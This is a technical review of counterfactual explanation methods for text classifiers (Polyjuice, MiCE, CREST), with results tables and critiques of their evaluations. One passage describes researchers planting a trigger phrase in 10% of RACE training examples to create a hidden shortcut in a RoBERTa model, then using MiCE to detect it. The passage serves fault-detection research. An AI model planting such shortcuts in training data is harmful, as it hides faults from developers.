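The study's prediction task comes from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which did include a second test. In that design, 32 undergraduates predicted a model's output on altered inputs, then repeated the task with explanations of the original predictions. Any improvement could therefore be credited to the explanations.

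One of the five methods they tested resembles a counterfactual explanation. It shows the user a series of word changes that ends with a different prediction. On film reviews, accuracy fell by 1.93 percentage points, averaged over this test and another that used entirely new inputs. The 95% confidence interval was ±13.25 points, so the method could have raised or lowered accuracy considerably. Its examples were also clumsy. One read "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", and Hase and Bansal found it hard to tell whether that sentence resembled the one in the test in ways that affected the model's prediction. Polyjuice's more fluent rewrites might do better, but a reader would still have to work out which features of an example carry over to the next case.

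Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that the explanations people rated highly were the ones that helped them predict correctly. This is a reason not to substitute users' opinions of surprising rewrites for a second test.

More recent work supports the idea that attribution scores need a supplement. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a language model in place of human participants to predict how three question-answering models would respond to a new question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of their earlier answer. Naming the most influential token changed the language model's accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, while quoting the most influential sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points. Hong and Roth did not test counterfactual examples as explanations, so their result is not evidence that Polyjuice's remedy works.

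### The explained model as a filter

Madsen and colleagues doubt that the selected rewrites are properly grounded in the explained model, because the model is "merely used as a filtering step". They describe the selection rule as a search for the largest changes in prediction and omit the half that looks for unexpectedly small ones, but the model is used as a filter in both halves.

The selected examples are still accurate, because the classifier does change its prediction for "woman", regardless of who or what wrote the rewrite. But a filter can only choose from the texts it receives. For example, Polyjuice has no control code for sarcasm, so if a sentiment classifier fails on sarcastic reviews, the pool may contain no example that reveals the failure. A user who finds nothing surprising therefore can't conclude that the classifier always behaves as expected. The rule also doesn't establish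 that a selected rewrite is the smallest change that would flip the prediction, which the standard formula for a counterfactual requires.

Madsen and colleagues also warn against justifying the same method by both robustness and interpretability. That warning applies here. A rule that searches for unexpected behaviour is good for finding faults, but explaining why the classifier called the original questions duplicates is a separate task, for which the strangest nearby result may not be the most relevant.

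Software that packages Polyjuice can make it seem more closely tied to the model than it is. Salesforce presents it as a "counterfactual explainer" in its *omnixai.explainers.nlp.counterfactual* package. The user supplies the classifier's prediction function and gets up to five examples per text by default, but the documentation doesn't mention selecting them by surprise.

### Patterns across many inputs

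A single rewrite can suggest a rule that the model doesn't follow. Wu and colleagues show this with a RoBERTa-based inference classifier. Earlier researchers had found that hypotheses containing negation are often labeled "contradiction" in the training data, so a model might learn to predict contradiction whenever a negating word appears.

To check, they began with one example. The premise is "A woman is holding a baby by a window" and the hypothesis is "This woman is looking out the window". The right label is neutral, since she may or may not be looking out, and it stays neutral if she is not. Polyjuice, with its control code set to negation, produced three rewrites of the hypothesis:

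- "No woman is looking out the window", which the classifier labelled a contradiction.
- "This woman isn't looking out the window", also labelled a contradiction.
- "This woman is not looking out the window", correctly labelled neutral.

This example suggests that the classifier treats "isn't" and "is not" differently. To find out whether it does so in general, the researchers generated negations for 895 randomly chosen cases that the classifier had correctly labelled neutral. They then grouped the rewrites by template, a short description of what changed.

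A program writes the templates by comparing each rewrite with its original. It describes the same edit at several levels of detail, from the exact words ("is reading" becomes "is not reading") to a grammatical category (a particle appears). The detailed version fits few other rewrites, while the general one also fits "are not playing". The program selects a small set of templates that together cover as many rewrites as possible. It gives priority to specific templates over abstract ones, and to templates that apply to many different originals. Without the second priority, Polyjuice's repeated replacements of "red" in one sentence could look like a general pattern.

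In groups of more than 400 rewrites, "not" and "n't" each changed the prediction from neutral to contradiction about 43% of the time, so the wider sample did not support the difference seen in the single example. Replacing a determiner such as "the" or "a" with "no" changed the prediction in 92.8% of 180 rewrites, and the single example could not have shown how much stronger this effect was.

Nobody labelled the rewrites, so these percentages are not error rates. In strict logic, a premise that neither supports nor rules out a statement also neither supports nor rules out the statement's exact negation, so the label should stay neutral. But a "not" in the middle of a sentence doesn't always negate the whole sentence, and people label less strictly than logic requires. Wu and colleagues accept that some of the changed predictions may be correct but say that many are not.

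After seeing the effect of "no", they tried other changes to the subject of the hypothesis by replacing it with a blank for Polyjuice to fill. The classifier labelled "Two women are looking out the window" neutral, "Ten women" a contradiction and "More than one person" an entailment, when all three should be neutral. They then collected entailment cases with a number in the hypothesis, such as "Two women are at a bar", and changed the number or added a qualifier.

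| Change to the hypothesis | Should the label change? | How often the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| One number to another | yes | 64.7% |
| The same, when the premise doesn't state the number | yes | 30.2% |
| Adding "more than" | yes | 52.6% |
| Adding "only" or "exactly" | yes, to neutral | 90% |
| Adding "at least" | no | never |

The fall from 64.7% to 30.2% suggests that the classifier compares the numbers in the two sentences instead of counting the people. When the premise contains "Two women" and the hypothesis contains "Three", it predicts a contradiction. When the premise mentions "a boy and a girl", it accepts both "two kids" and "three kids". One pair of sentences could have revealed the mistake, but finding its likely cause required comparing groups.

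Some evidence also suggests that people can use general patterns better than explanations of single examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident about whether they were genuine or fake. The participants saw explanations during practice rounds but not during the test. When the classifier was based on BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, highlighting the influential words in each practice review helped no more than giving no explanation. Participants did significantly better after seeing words that usually push a review towards one class, taken from a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier. However, no explanation clearly helped them predict the classifier's output. The study tested lists of words, not templates of changes, so it supports Polyjuice's approach only indirectly.

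### Contrast sets

To count a model's errors, a researcher needs the true label of each rewrite. Contrast sets, the hand-edited test examples that also appear in Polyjuice's training data, pair each text with a close variant that has a different true label. A model that relies on superficial clues may label the original correctly but mislabel the variant, because most of those clues are unchanged. Wu and colleagues built their own contrast sets by having Polyjuice write the variants and paying crowd workers to label them.

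A worker saw three rewrites of each original, which a program had chosen to differ from one another in words, control codes and grammar. The worker labelled each one or rejected it as unnatural. Two workers labelled every rewrite, and the researchers kept it only if the two workers agreed on the label and at least one considered it valid. The researchers also mixed in rewrites with known answers to identify careless workers. They discarded rewrites that had the same label as the original, which made up 40% to 63% of the total, depending on the task.

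They tested several publicly available classifiers and reported the best one for each task:

| Task | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewrites | Fall in points | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8% | 84.9% | 8.9 | 76.1% |
| Natural language inference | 91.6% | 72.3% | 19.3 | 56.4% |
| Duplicate questions | 87.5% | 75.3% | 12.2 | 61.1% |

Consistency is the share of cases in which the classifier is right about both the original and its rewrite. The figures are lower than the accuracies would allow if every original had exactly one rewrite. For inference, consistency would then be at least 91.6 + 72.3 − 100 = 63.9%. Presumably some originals had several rewrites, and the classifier had to get all of them right.

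On the sets that specialists had written, accuracy fell by 9.8 points on average, and consistency was about 64%. Polyjuice's sets were about as hard or harder, although the workers only had to label sentences. But wrong labels also lower a classifier's score, so a harder set is not necessarily a better one. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the sentiment rewrites and agreed with the crowd on 88%. The 12% disagreement is larger than the 8.9-point fall for sentiment, so disagreement over labels could account for part of that fall. The larger falls on the other two tasks are harder to explain this way, but the published check covers only sentiment.

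The sets for those two tasks are also unbalanced. A small edit can easily turn duplicate questions into different ones but can seldom do the reverse, so the researchers started with more duplicates and, for inference, more entailments. The results therefore mostly show whether a classifier detects when a small change breaks a match between two texts, and give less evidence about changes in the other direction.

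## How MiCE masks influential words and searches for a small edit

MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing), from Ross and colleagues, searches for a rewrite that changes the classifier's prediction, a search that Polyjuice leaves to the user. It uses the classifier to choose which words to replace and to check whether the replacements change the prediction.

### Explaining one answer against another

MiCE is designed to explain why a model made one prediction rather than another. Ross and colleagues take their main example from RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice reading questions. The question is how Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home. The passage, a letter to Ann, includes the words "My husband and I will go to meet you at the train station", and the model answers "by train".

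To explain why the model did not answer "on foot", MiCE changes "the train station" to "your home on foot", and the model switches to that answer. This suggests that the mention of the station led to the original prediction. To explain why the answer was not "by car", MiCE would have to find a different edit. In the "on foot" example, MiCE also changes "Our town is small" to "Our house is small", which probably makes no difference to the answer. MiCE's edits are usually small, but they can include unnecessary changes.

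Wang and colleagues call this family of methods "identify and then generate". A masker chooses which words to remove, and an editor, a language model, fills the gaps. If the masker removes too few words, the prediction may not change, and if it removes too many, little of the original text remains. Some methods choose words by their frequency or grammatical role, which requires only the text. MiCE chooses the words that most influence the classifier, so it also requires access to the classifier.

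Later generators kept this division of work. *CREST* (2023) trains a separate model as the masker but trains its editor the way MiCE does. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) describes ZeroCF, which uses feature-importance scores to find the words that should guide a large language model's rewrite.

### Stage 1: training the editor

MiCE's masker scores each token by its gradient. A classifier receives every token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and calculates a logit for each class, which is the raw score that it later converts into a probability. Let z be the logit for the chosen class and e(t, j) the j-th number in the embedding of token t. The token's score is:

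score(t) = Σⱼ |∂z / ∂e(t, j)|

Each term measures how fast the logit would change if that number changed slightly. The token's score is the sum of the terms' absolute values, called the L1 norm. If an embedding had only three numbers, with gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the score would be 0.8. Absolute values discard the sign, so a high score means the classifier is sensitive to the word, whether the word counts for or against the class.

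The masker removes the highest-scoring tokens and leaves a single gap for each run of neighbouring ones. During training, it removes a randomly chosen share of the tokens, between 20% and 55%. MiCE then puts the label in front of the text and trains T5 to restore the missing words. For "It is great for kids", T5 might receive "label: positive. input: It is [gap] for kids" and learn to write "great". From negative texts, it learns that a similar gap often contains a word such as "terrible" when the label is "negative".

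This training needs no pairs of original and rewritten texts. Ross and colleagues reused the labelled texts on which they had trained the classifier, whereas Polyjuice required examples of every kind of change. The labels also give the model information about the target class, which ordinary mask-filling models lack.

The labels can be the true ones or the classifier's own predictions. A developer who has the labelled training data can use either, while someone studying another person's model may have only its predictions. For RACE, the editor receives the question, all the answer choices and the chosen answer. The masker removes words only from the passage.

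### Stage 2: searching for an edit

To explain a prediction, MiCE gives the trained editor a label that does not match the text. The search works as follows:

1. Choose the contrast label, the class that the edit should produce. Ross and colleagues used the classifier's second most probable class.
2. Calculate the gradient scores and mask a certain percentage of the tokens.
3. Put the contrast label in front of the masked text and have the editor generate 15 versions.
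4. Run the classifier on each version and record the probability of the contrast label.
5. Try a smaller percentage if a version changed the prediction to the contrast label, or a larger one if none did. Repeat until the search has tried four percentages.
6. If every version has failed, keep the three with the highest contrast probability and start another round from each of them. Stop after three rounds.

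Step 5 is a binary search over the percentage of tokens to mask, halving the remaining range each time. The range runs from 0% to 55%, so an ordinary binary search would start at 27.5% and, if every level succeeded, continue with about 13.8%, 6.9% and 3.4%. The IMDB reviews average about 230 tokens, so the smallest of these masks would remove about eight tokens from a review of average length. The final edit can be even smaller, because the editor may put some of the original words back.

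Ross and colleagues write that the search stops as soon as an edit succeeds, but MiCE presumably finishes the current round first. A binary search moves to a smaller mask only after a success, and they report the smallest edit when MiCE finds several.

Steps 3 to 6 are a beam search, which carries the best few candidates from one round to the next. MiCE ranks candidates by the probability of the contrast label, regardless of edit size, so only the masking percentage keeps the edits small during the search.

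### The cost of a search

The first round starts from one text and tries 15 versions at each of four levels, which takes 1 × 4 × 15 = 60 classifier queries. Each later round starts from three texts and takes 3 × 4 × 15 = 180. The maximum is therefore:

60 + 180 + 180 = 420 queries

The editor also writes 420 versions, and the classifier calculates gradients for up to seven texts. These counts agree with Ross and colleagues' figure of 180 queries for each round after the first. The true maximum can be slightly higher, because T5 sometimes produces garbled output when a text has many gaps. When that happens, MiCE keeps the usable part, queries the classifier on the partly filled texts and generates new versions from the best three.

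Gilo and Markovitch (2022), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, give a higher total of about 1,080 calls. They count each generated version and each classifier query as a separate call, and assume 360 calls in every round. But the first round starts from a single text and needs only 120 calls, so the total should be 840 by their method of counting.

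MiCE took about 15 seconds on average to edit an IMDB review, or about 21 hours for 5,000 reviews. Measuring the fluency of each edit took another 16.5 seconds. Ross and colleagues therefore tested MiCE on 5,000 of the 25,000 reviews in the IMDB test set.

### Results on three tasks

Ross and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier for each of three datasets: IMDB, RACE and Newsgroups. Newsgroups is a collection of online messages, which they sorted into six topic classes. The results below come from editors trained on the classifiers' predicted labels. Edit size is the normalized edit distance, and the ideal fluency ratio is 1.

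| Dataset | Texts | Classifier accuracy | Flip rate | Edit size | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 5,000 | 95.9% | 100% | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 7,307 | 85.3% | 99.2% | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| RACE | 4,934 | 84% | 91.5% | 0.331 | 0.981 |

Training on true labels instead of the classifier's predictions raised the flip rate on RACE to 94.5% and made the edits slightly larger on all three datasets, so a user who has only the predictions loses little by training on them.

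MiCE's flip rates are high, but its edits are not always easy to read as explanations. On RACE, it makes about one word edit for every three words of the passage, and a reader has to work out which edits mattered.

The fluency ratios probably make MiCE's edits look more fluent than they are, because Ross and colleagues calculated them with T5, the model they used to build the editor. The ratios also don't measure whether a text makes sense. In one Newsgroups message, the writer was planning a trip to Chicago for a first "live-and-in-person Cubs game". MiCE turned the game into a "Christian immersion" to change the predicted class to "soc". In a message about the history of a baseball stadium, it replaced the New York Giants with the New York Atheists. Nobody would write such messages, but the edits do show which words the classifier associates with each class.

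### What the ablations isolate

Ross and colleagues removed parts of MiCE one at a time to find out how much each contributed. On IMDB, the editor trained on predicted labels gave these results:

| Version of MiCE | Flip rate | Edit size |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 0.173 |
| Random masks instead of gradient masks | 100% | 0.257 |
| Label only in training | 99.9% | 0.327 |
| No editor training (ordinary T5) | 99.5% | 0.360 |
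| Label only in the search | 99.7% | 0.362 |
| Label in neither stage | 99.4% | 0.369 |

The flip rate barely changes because the search tries so many versions that even a poor editor usually flips the prediction by chance. The edits are larger, though, because a poor editor needs larger gaps before one of its versions works.

The target label has the largest effect on edit size, but only if the editor receives it during both training and search. Adding the label only during search reduces edit size by 0.007, because the editor was not trained to use it, while adding it only during training reduces edit size by 0.042. Adding it in both stages reduces edit size by 0.196, four times the sum of the separate reductions. The versions with and without the label both choose words by their gradients, so this comparison isolates the label's effect.

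The random-mask test isolates the effect of using gradients to choose which words to mask. Random masks made the edits about 50% larger on IMDB. On RACE, they increased the edit size from 0.331 to 0.440 and lowered the flip rate from 91.5% to 79.9%. Ross and colleagues describe this test as a change to Stage 1. If they kept gradient masks in the search, the test measures how much the editor gains from training on influential words, but not how much the gradients help to find the right words in a new text.

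Madsen and colleagues treat the same test as a check that the gradients reflect how the classifier works. The test gives some support for this, since masking random words worked less well than masking the words chosen by gradient, but it doesn't compare gradients with LIME, SHAP or any other way of scoring words.

### Comparison with human edits

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those of specialists who had edited IMDB reviews to reverse their true label. They used the 76 reviews for which the specialists' edit also changed the classifier's prediction. MiCE also changed the prediction for all 76. The specialists' edits had an average size of 0.149 and a fluency ratio of 1.01, compared with 0.179 and 0.949 for MiCE.

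On average, MiCE changed only 29.8% of the words that the specialists had changed. This low overlap doesn't mean either edit is wrong, since Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers also chose mostly different words from each other, and the specialists were trying to change the opinion, while MiCE looks only for a change in the prediction.

*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) repeated the comparison on 488 IMDB reviews with a different classifier, based on BERT, and also used sentence pairs from SNLI. Distance here is the raw number of token edits, and lower perplexity is better.

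| Dataset | Editor | Flip rate | Distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 62.1 |
| IMDB | Specialists | 81% | 29.3 | 56.2 |
| IMDB | Crowd workers | 85% | 25.0 | 52.4 |
| SNLI | MiCE | 85% | 5.64 | 160 |
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 75% | 4.06 | 72.1 |

MiCE changed more predictions than people did, but it needed larger edits. It changed about 30% more tokens than the specialists and about 50% more than the crowd workers, a wider gap than in Ross and colleagues' test. Its text was also less natural, especially on SNLI. On IMDB, ChatGPT's ratings of grammar, cohesiveness and fluency averaged 2.77 out of 5 for MiCE and more than 2.9 for both groups of people.

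MiCE can leave a text inconsistent. In one short review, it replaced negative words such as "terrible" and "trash" with positive ones but left the phrase "screwed up". The classifier's prediction had already changed, so the search did not require further edits. Human editors of the same review changed that phrase too.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that, of the methods they tested, only MiCE often produced edits with a target-class probability near 0.5. This fits the way the search stops. Such an edit shows what is barely enough to change the prediction, but another small change might change it back.

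### Finding faults in a model

MiCE's edits can help a developer investigate a wrong answer. In one RACE passage, George takes Mark up in a plane and does tricks. Mark is relieved to land and thanks George for "those two trips", explaining that he means his first and his last. The question asks how often Mark went up in George's plane, and the model wrongly answers "twice".

To get the contrast answer, "only once", MiCE edited the conversation at the end. It replaced "trips" with "tricks", among other changes, and the model switched to the correct answer. Ross and colleagues suggest that the model may have trouble with non-literal language. The edit locates the problem in Mark's joke, but the model may just have matched "two trips" with "twice". A developer would have to test other jokes, and other passages with misleading numbers, to tell these explanations apart.

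Individual edits can also suggest a fault that affects the whole dataset. One IMDB review praised a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with a rating of 7/10. When MiCE changed the rating to 4/10, the prediction turned negative, although the text was still overwhelmingly positive. The result therefore resembles an adversarial example, but it is useful because it suggests that the classifier gives the rating too much weight.

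To find out whether this was common, Ross and colleagues selected the 902 edits that changed no more than about one word in twenty. They then looked for tokens that MiCE removed or inserted much more often than their frequency in the original reviews would predict. The five most extreme tokens in each group were:

| Target prediction | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
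| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Ratings appear in all four groups. Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review contains a rating, the classifier may ignore everything else. The table supports only the weaker claim that ratings often have a strong influence, because the selection favours reviews in which a tiny edit is enough to change the prediction, and these may be the ones that contain a rating. A more direct test would be to change only the rating in a large sample of reviews and count how many predictions change. Some reliance on ratings is reasonable, since Kaushik's workers also raised ratings when they made reviews positive.

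Ross and colleagues also tested MiCE on a fault they had created. In 10% of the RACE training examples, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer, so that a model could learn to choose the answer nearest to the phrase. The resulting model scored 84% on the test set, the same as the normal model, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault.

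In one passage, all four of a man's children went to Peking University. MiCE inserted "It is interesting to note that three of them got good marks", and the model's answer changed from "All" to "Three", although the passage still stated that all four had gone there. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of MiCE's edits for this model. Feature attribution scores only words already in the text, so it could not have found the phrase in these passages.

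The 17.2% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the editor was trained on the same altered passages, as MiCE's usual procedure implies, it would sometimes write the phrase even if the phrase had no effect on the classifier's prediction. Running the same editor with a classifier trained on unaltered passages would show how much of the figure comes from the classifier. The researchers also knew which phrase to look for, while a developer would have to notice it among thousands of edits.

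### Access to gradients and the missing proof of minimality

MiCE requires a model whose gradients the user can calculate. It works with neural networks that the user can run, but not with decision trees or models available only through an online service that returns predictions. Ross and colleagues call MiCE "model-agnostic" in one passage, but elsewhere they correctly limit it to differentiable models.

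Each new task also needs its own editor. Ross, Marasović and Peters's public code repository, *Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, provides trained classifiers and editors for the three original tasks. For any other task, the user has to write data-loading code, train a classifier in the format MiCE requires and then train an editor.

TCE-SEARCH, the method that Gilo and Markovitch developed, works without gradients. They designed it so that users could change their requirements, such as the measure of distance, without retraining a model. It replaces, inserts and deletes words, and chooses which version to develop next by combining its distance from the original with the probability that the classifier gives the target class. The researchers compared it with MiCE on texts of up to 256 words, using Ross and colleagues' own IMDB classifier:

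| Texts | MiCE edit size | TCE-SEARCH edit size |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp business reviews | 0.266 | 0.560 |
| Amazon game reviews | 0.320 | 0.448 |
| Tweets about airlines | 0.269 | 0.257 |
| SST film reviews | 0.256 | 0.207 |

MiCE made much smaller edits than TCE-SEARCH to the Yelp and Amazon reviews. TCE-SEARCH made smaller edits on SST, and the difference for tweets was not statistically significant. When Gilo and Markovitch measured the change in meaning instead of counting words, TCE-SEARCH stayed closer to the original on all four datasets, but it had a budget of 2,000 calls, far more than MiCE uses. If a method found no valid edit, they substituted the nearest training text from the target class, so the averages also reflect how often each method failed.

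Gradients may therefore save the most effort on longer texts, where a search has more words to choose from. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) also reports that on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, a method with access to the classifier's internals produced valid counterfactuals significantly more often than methods based on large language models.

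Despite its name, MiCE may miss the smallest edit, because it samples only a limited number of versions at a few masking levels and stops once it succeeds. The sampling is random, so a second run may produce a different edit.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a stricter standard, under which an edit is minimal if no part of it would change the prediction to the contrast label on its own. For Ann's journey, this would mean restoring "town" and checking whether the model still answered "on foot". Testing every combination soon takes too many queries, since ten separate changes have 1,024 combinations. Undoing the changes one at a time would take only ten queries and would expose many unnecessary changes. An edit that met the stricter standard still might not be the smallest possible, because changing different words could produce the same prediction with fewer changes.

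## How CREST learns the mask and fills it

MiCE needs a search because gradient scores rank the words in a text but don't determine how many of them to replace. CREST (ContRastive Edits with Sparse raTionalization), presented by Treviso, Ross, Guerreiro and Martins, replaces this search with a masker that learns during training which words to select, then selects them in one step. CREST trains its editor the same way MiCE does.

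### Rationalizers

CREST's masker is a rationalizer, a classifier made of two parts. The generator processes the whole text and selects some of its tokens, which form the rationale. The predictor then classifies the text using only those tokens. For a text x of n tokens:

z = generator(x)

ŷ = predictor(x ⊙ z)

The mask z is a list of n numbers, with 1 for each selected token and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ means position-by-position multiplication, which blanks out the unselected tokens before the predictor receives the text. The predicted class is ŷ.

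Researchers train the generator and predictor together on labelled texts, without anyone marking which words matter. If the generator leaves out useful words, the predictor makes more errors, and training adjusts the generator to select better ones. A rationalizer also needs a limit on the size of the rationale, because selecting every token wouldn't show which ones mattered.

MiCE's gradient scores come from an ordinary classifier, which uses the whole text. A rationalizer's predictor receives none of the words outside the rationale.

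Rationalizers are hard to train because each token is either in the rationale or out of it. A tiny change in a token's score usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the network has no gradient to learn from. Many earlier rationalizers selected tokens at random, with learned probabilities, and estimated a gradient from the samples. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, found that several of these models tended to select the whole text or nothing, and therefore had to fix the length of the rationale when testing them.

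### SPECTRA and its budget

CREST uses the rationalizer SPECTRA, which selects tokens without any random step. SPECTRA gives each token a score sᵢ and looks for the mask that solves:

maximize Σ sᵢzᵢ + r Σ zᵢzᵢ₊₁ subject to Σ zᵢ ≤ ⌈Bn⌉

The budget B is the largest share of the text the rationale may cover, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The bonus r rewards selecting neighbouring tokens, because a phrase is easier to read than scattered words.

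Take a ten-word review, counting each word as one token: "The acting is superb and the plot is very gripping". With B = 0.3, the rationale can have at most ⌈0.3 × 10⌉ = 3 tokens. An eleventh word would raise the limit to ⌈3.3⌉ = 4. Suppose that "superb" scores 2.0, "gripping" 1.5, "acting" 0.5, "very" 0.4 and every other word 0, and that r is 0.2. The two best selections are:

- "acting", "superb" and "gripping", with a total of 4.0 and no neighbours.
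- "superb", "very" and "gripping", with a total of 3.9 plus a bonus of 0.2 for "very gripping", making 4.1.

SPECTRA therefore selects "superb", "very" and "gripping". In their own experiments, Guerreiro and Martins set the bonus to 0.001 or 0.005, so it probably changed the selection only when scores were nearly tied.

Even this short review has 176 possible masks of up to three tokens, and a full-length review has far too many to test. SPECTRA avoids testing them all by processing the text in order and tracking how much of the budget it has used.

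The maximization still makes an all-or-nothing choice, so it can't be trained directly. SparseMAP solves this problem by letting each zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1 and subtracting ½Σzᵢ² from the total. Suppose two non-adjacent tokens, with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, compete for a single place. The plain maximization gives the mask (1, 0), while SparseMAP gives (0.6, 0.4). If the scores change to 0.7 and 0.3, the SparseMAP mask changes to (0.7, 0.3), which provides the gradient needed for training.

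During training, the predictor receives the tokens scaled by these fractional values. At test time, Guerreiro and Martins divide the scores by 0.001 before solving the problem. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 become 600 and 400, a difference so large that SparseMAP returns (1, 0).

With a budget of 20%, SPECTRA classified IMDB reviews as well as a model that used the full text. Both had an average F1 of 0.90, where F1 is an accuracy score between 0 and 1. Over five training runs, SPECTRA's score stayed between 0.89 and 0.90, while one rationalizer with random selection ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. However, SPECTRA was slower to train, taking about ten minutes for each pass through the IMDB training data, compared with about two for the other rationalizers.

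In a single run, SPECTRA reached an F1 of 0.891 with a budget of only 2%, or about five tokens of a 230-token review. Long reviews evidently repeat their opinion many times. On the single sentences of SST, which have less repetition, the same budget gave an F1 of 0.578. Repetition matters for CREST because a few words can be enough to recognize an opinion even when many more would have to change to reverse it.

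### From a mask to a rewrite

CREST turns the ten-word review into a negative one in four steps:

1. The masker, a SPECTRA rationalizer trained for the task with a chosen budget, selects "superb", "very" and "gripping".
2. CREST replaces each run of selected tokens with a gap: "The acting is [gap] and the plot is [gap]".
3. It puts the opposite label, "negative", in front of the text.
4. T5 fills the gaps, perhaps with "wooden" and "painfully slow".

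The result would be "The acting is wooden and the plot is painfully slow". Three of the ten words have changed, so the edit distance is 0.3. T5 can use the label because it was trained with labels, as MiCE's editor was.

Treviso and colleagues' description and examples show that CREST's editor, G, replaces the tokens with z = 1. Their formula for the rewrite, x̃ ∼ G(x ⊙ z), is easy to misread because in a rationalizer x ⊙ z keeps those tokens. Read literally, the formula means that the editor would keep "superb" and "very gripping" and rewrite everything else. The expression x ⊙ (1 − z) would describe the editor's input more clearly.

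For natural language inference, CREST joins the premise and the hypothesis into one input. It only converts between entailment and contradiction, because Treviso and colleagues considered the neutral class too subtle. In one example, the premise describes a woman hitting a tennis ball, and CREST changes the hypothesis "A woman is playing tennis" to "A woman is playing basketball".

CREST needs one mask and one run of the editor for each text, while MiCE may generate and test 420 versions. CREST also doesn't have to query a classifier while writing. Its masker is differentiable from end to end, so researchers can train it further, as Treviso and colleagues do to improve rationalizers.

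In return, CREST gives up two advantages of MiCE's search. MiCE adjusts the number of masked words to each text, while a CREST masker applies the same percentage limit to every text. MiCE also checks whether the prediction has changed and tries again if it hasn't. CREST does neither, so some of its rewrites miss the target label.

### The comparison on film reviews

Treviso and colleagues compared CREST with several other generators and with the rewrites by Kaushik's crowd workers. The table gives their main results for IMDB. The original reviews averaged 184 tokens and had a perplexity of 66.5. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and lower self-BLEU means more diversity.

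| Method | Label validity | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Edit distance | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 93.44% | 72.9 | 81.7 | 0.14 | 184 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 93.24% | 50.7 | 23.1 | 0.66 | 194 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.82% | 67.3 | 57.6 | 0.33 | 181 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.20% | 89.9 | 20.7 | 0.65 | 116 |
| MiCE, 30% masked | 76.80% | 79.4 | 49.6 | 0.39 | 161 |
| MiCE with search | 72.13% | 76.7 | 73.8 | 0.20 | 171 |
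| Polyjuice | 36.69% | 68.6 | 56.4 | 0.45 | 95 |

At 50% masking, CREST beats MiCE in validity by 10 percentage points at almost the same edit distance. At 30% masking, CREST is one point behind MiCE, although its edits are smaller and its text is more predictable. Treviso and colleagues write that CREST outperforms the other methods by a wide margin in validity and fluency, but for validity this is true only at 50% masking. CREST matches the validity of the crowd workers only by making edits almost five times as large.

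Treviso and colleagues computed the validity figures by running a separate RoBERTa classifier, the judge, on the finished texts. It labelled 97.95% of the original reviews correctly, but its label matched the intended one for only 93.44% of the crowd workers' rewrites. Some of those rewrites may have failed to convey the intended label, or the judge may be less accurate on altered reviews, so a difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

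A judge also measures something different from what MiCE was built to do, which is to change the explained model's prediction. In tests by Ross and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, MiCE did this for every IMDB review, but here the judge accepted only 72.13% of the edits that MiCE found with its search. MiCE stops as soon as a text crosses the explained model's decision boundary, and the judge's boundary may be elsewhere. A low score in this table therefore doesn't show that MiCE failed to explain its own classifier. *iFlip* (2026), which presents a more recent generator, measures success on the explained model instead.

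Treviso and colleagues also changed MiCE for the comparison. They replaced its RoBERTa classifier with one based on T5, turned off the filter that removes unsuccessful edits, and added versions that mask a fixed 30% or 50% of the tokens instead of searching for a percentage. These changes make the comparison of the maskers fairer, because both methods then use the same kind of editor and neither discards unsuccessful edits. But the fixed-mask versions differ from how MiCE's developers intended it to be used. The version with the search still uses the classifier to set the masking percentage.

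The fixed masks also led MiCE to lose text. At 50% masking, its rewrites averaged 116 tokens, over a third shorter than the originals, so more than half of its edit distance probably comes from deletions. Its text was the least predictable in the table, with a perplexity of 89.9. One possible cause is that gradient scores pick out scattered words, leaving T5 many separate gaps that it fills badly. SPECTRA's preference for neighbouring tokens would leave fewer and longer gaps. Treviso and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

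Polyjuice was at a greater disadvantage because it had no target label. Its 36.69% should be compared with the score for returning every review unchanged, which would be about 2% because the judge mislabels about that share of the originals. The 50% expected from random guessing is the wrong baseline, since Polyjuice may leave the opinion unchanged. Its rewrites were also only half as long as the reviews, as one might expect from a model trained on prompts of up to 120 tokens. Most of its edit distance therefore likely comes from missing text rather than deliberate changes.

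The self-BLEU column adds little to the comparison because it ranks the methods in almost the same order as edit distance. CREST's low self-BLEU at 50% masking mostly reflects how much of each review it rewrote.

### Why GPT-2 preferred CREST's reviews

At 50% masking, CREST's reviews had a perplexity of 50.7, lower than that of both the crowd workers' rewrites and the original reviews. People wrote the originals, so lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean more natural English.

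The likely reason is that CREST tends to replace specific remarks with stock phrases. In one published example, generated with 30% masking, the original review praises a film's accurate dialogue and compares the film to a documentary. CREST's version includes "It's not a good movie it's just a bad movie", a sentence whose words are all easy to predict but which few reviewers would write.

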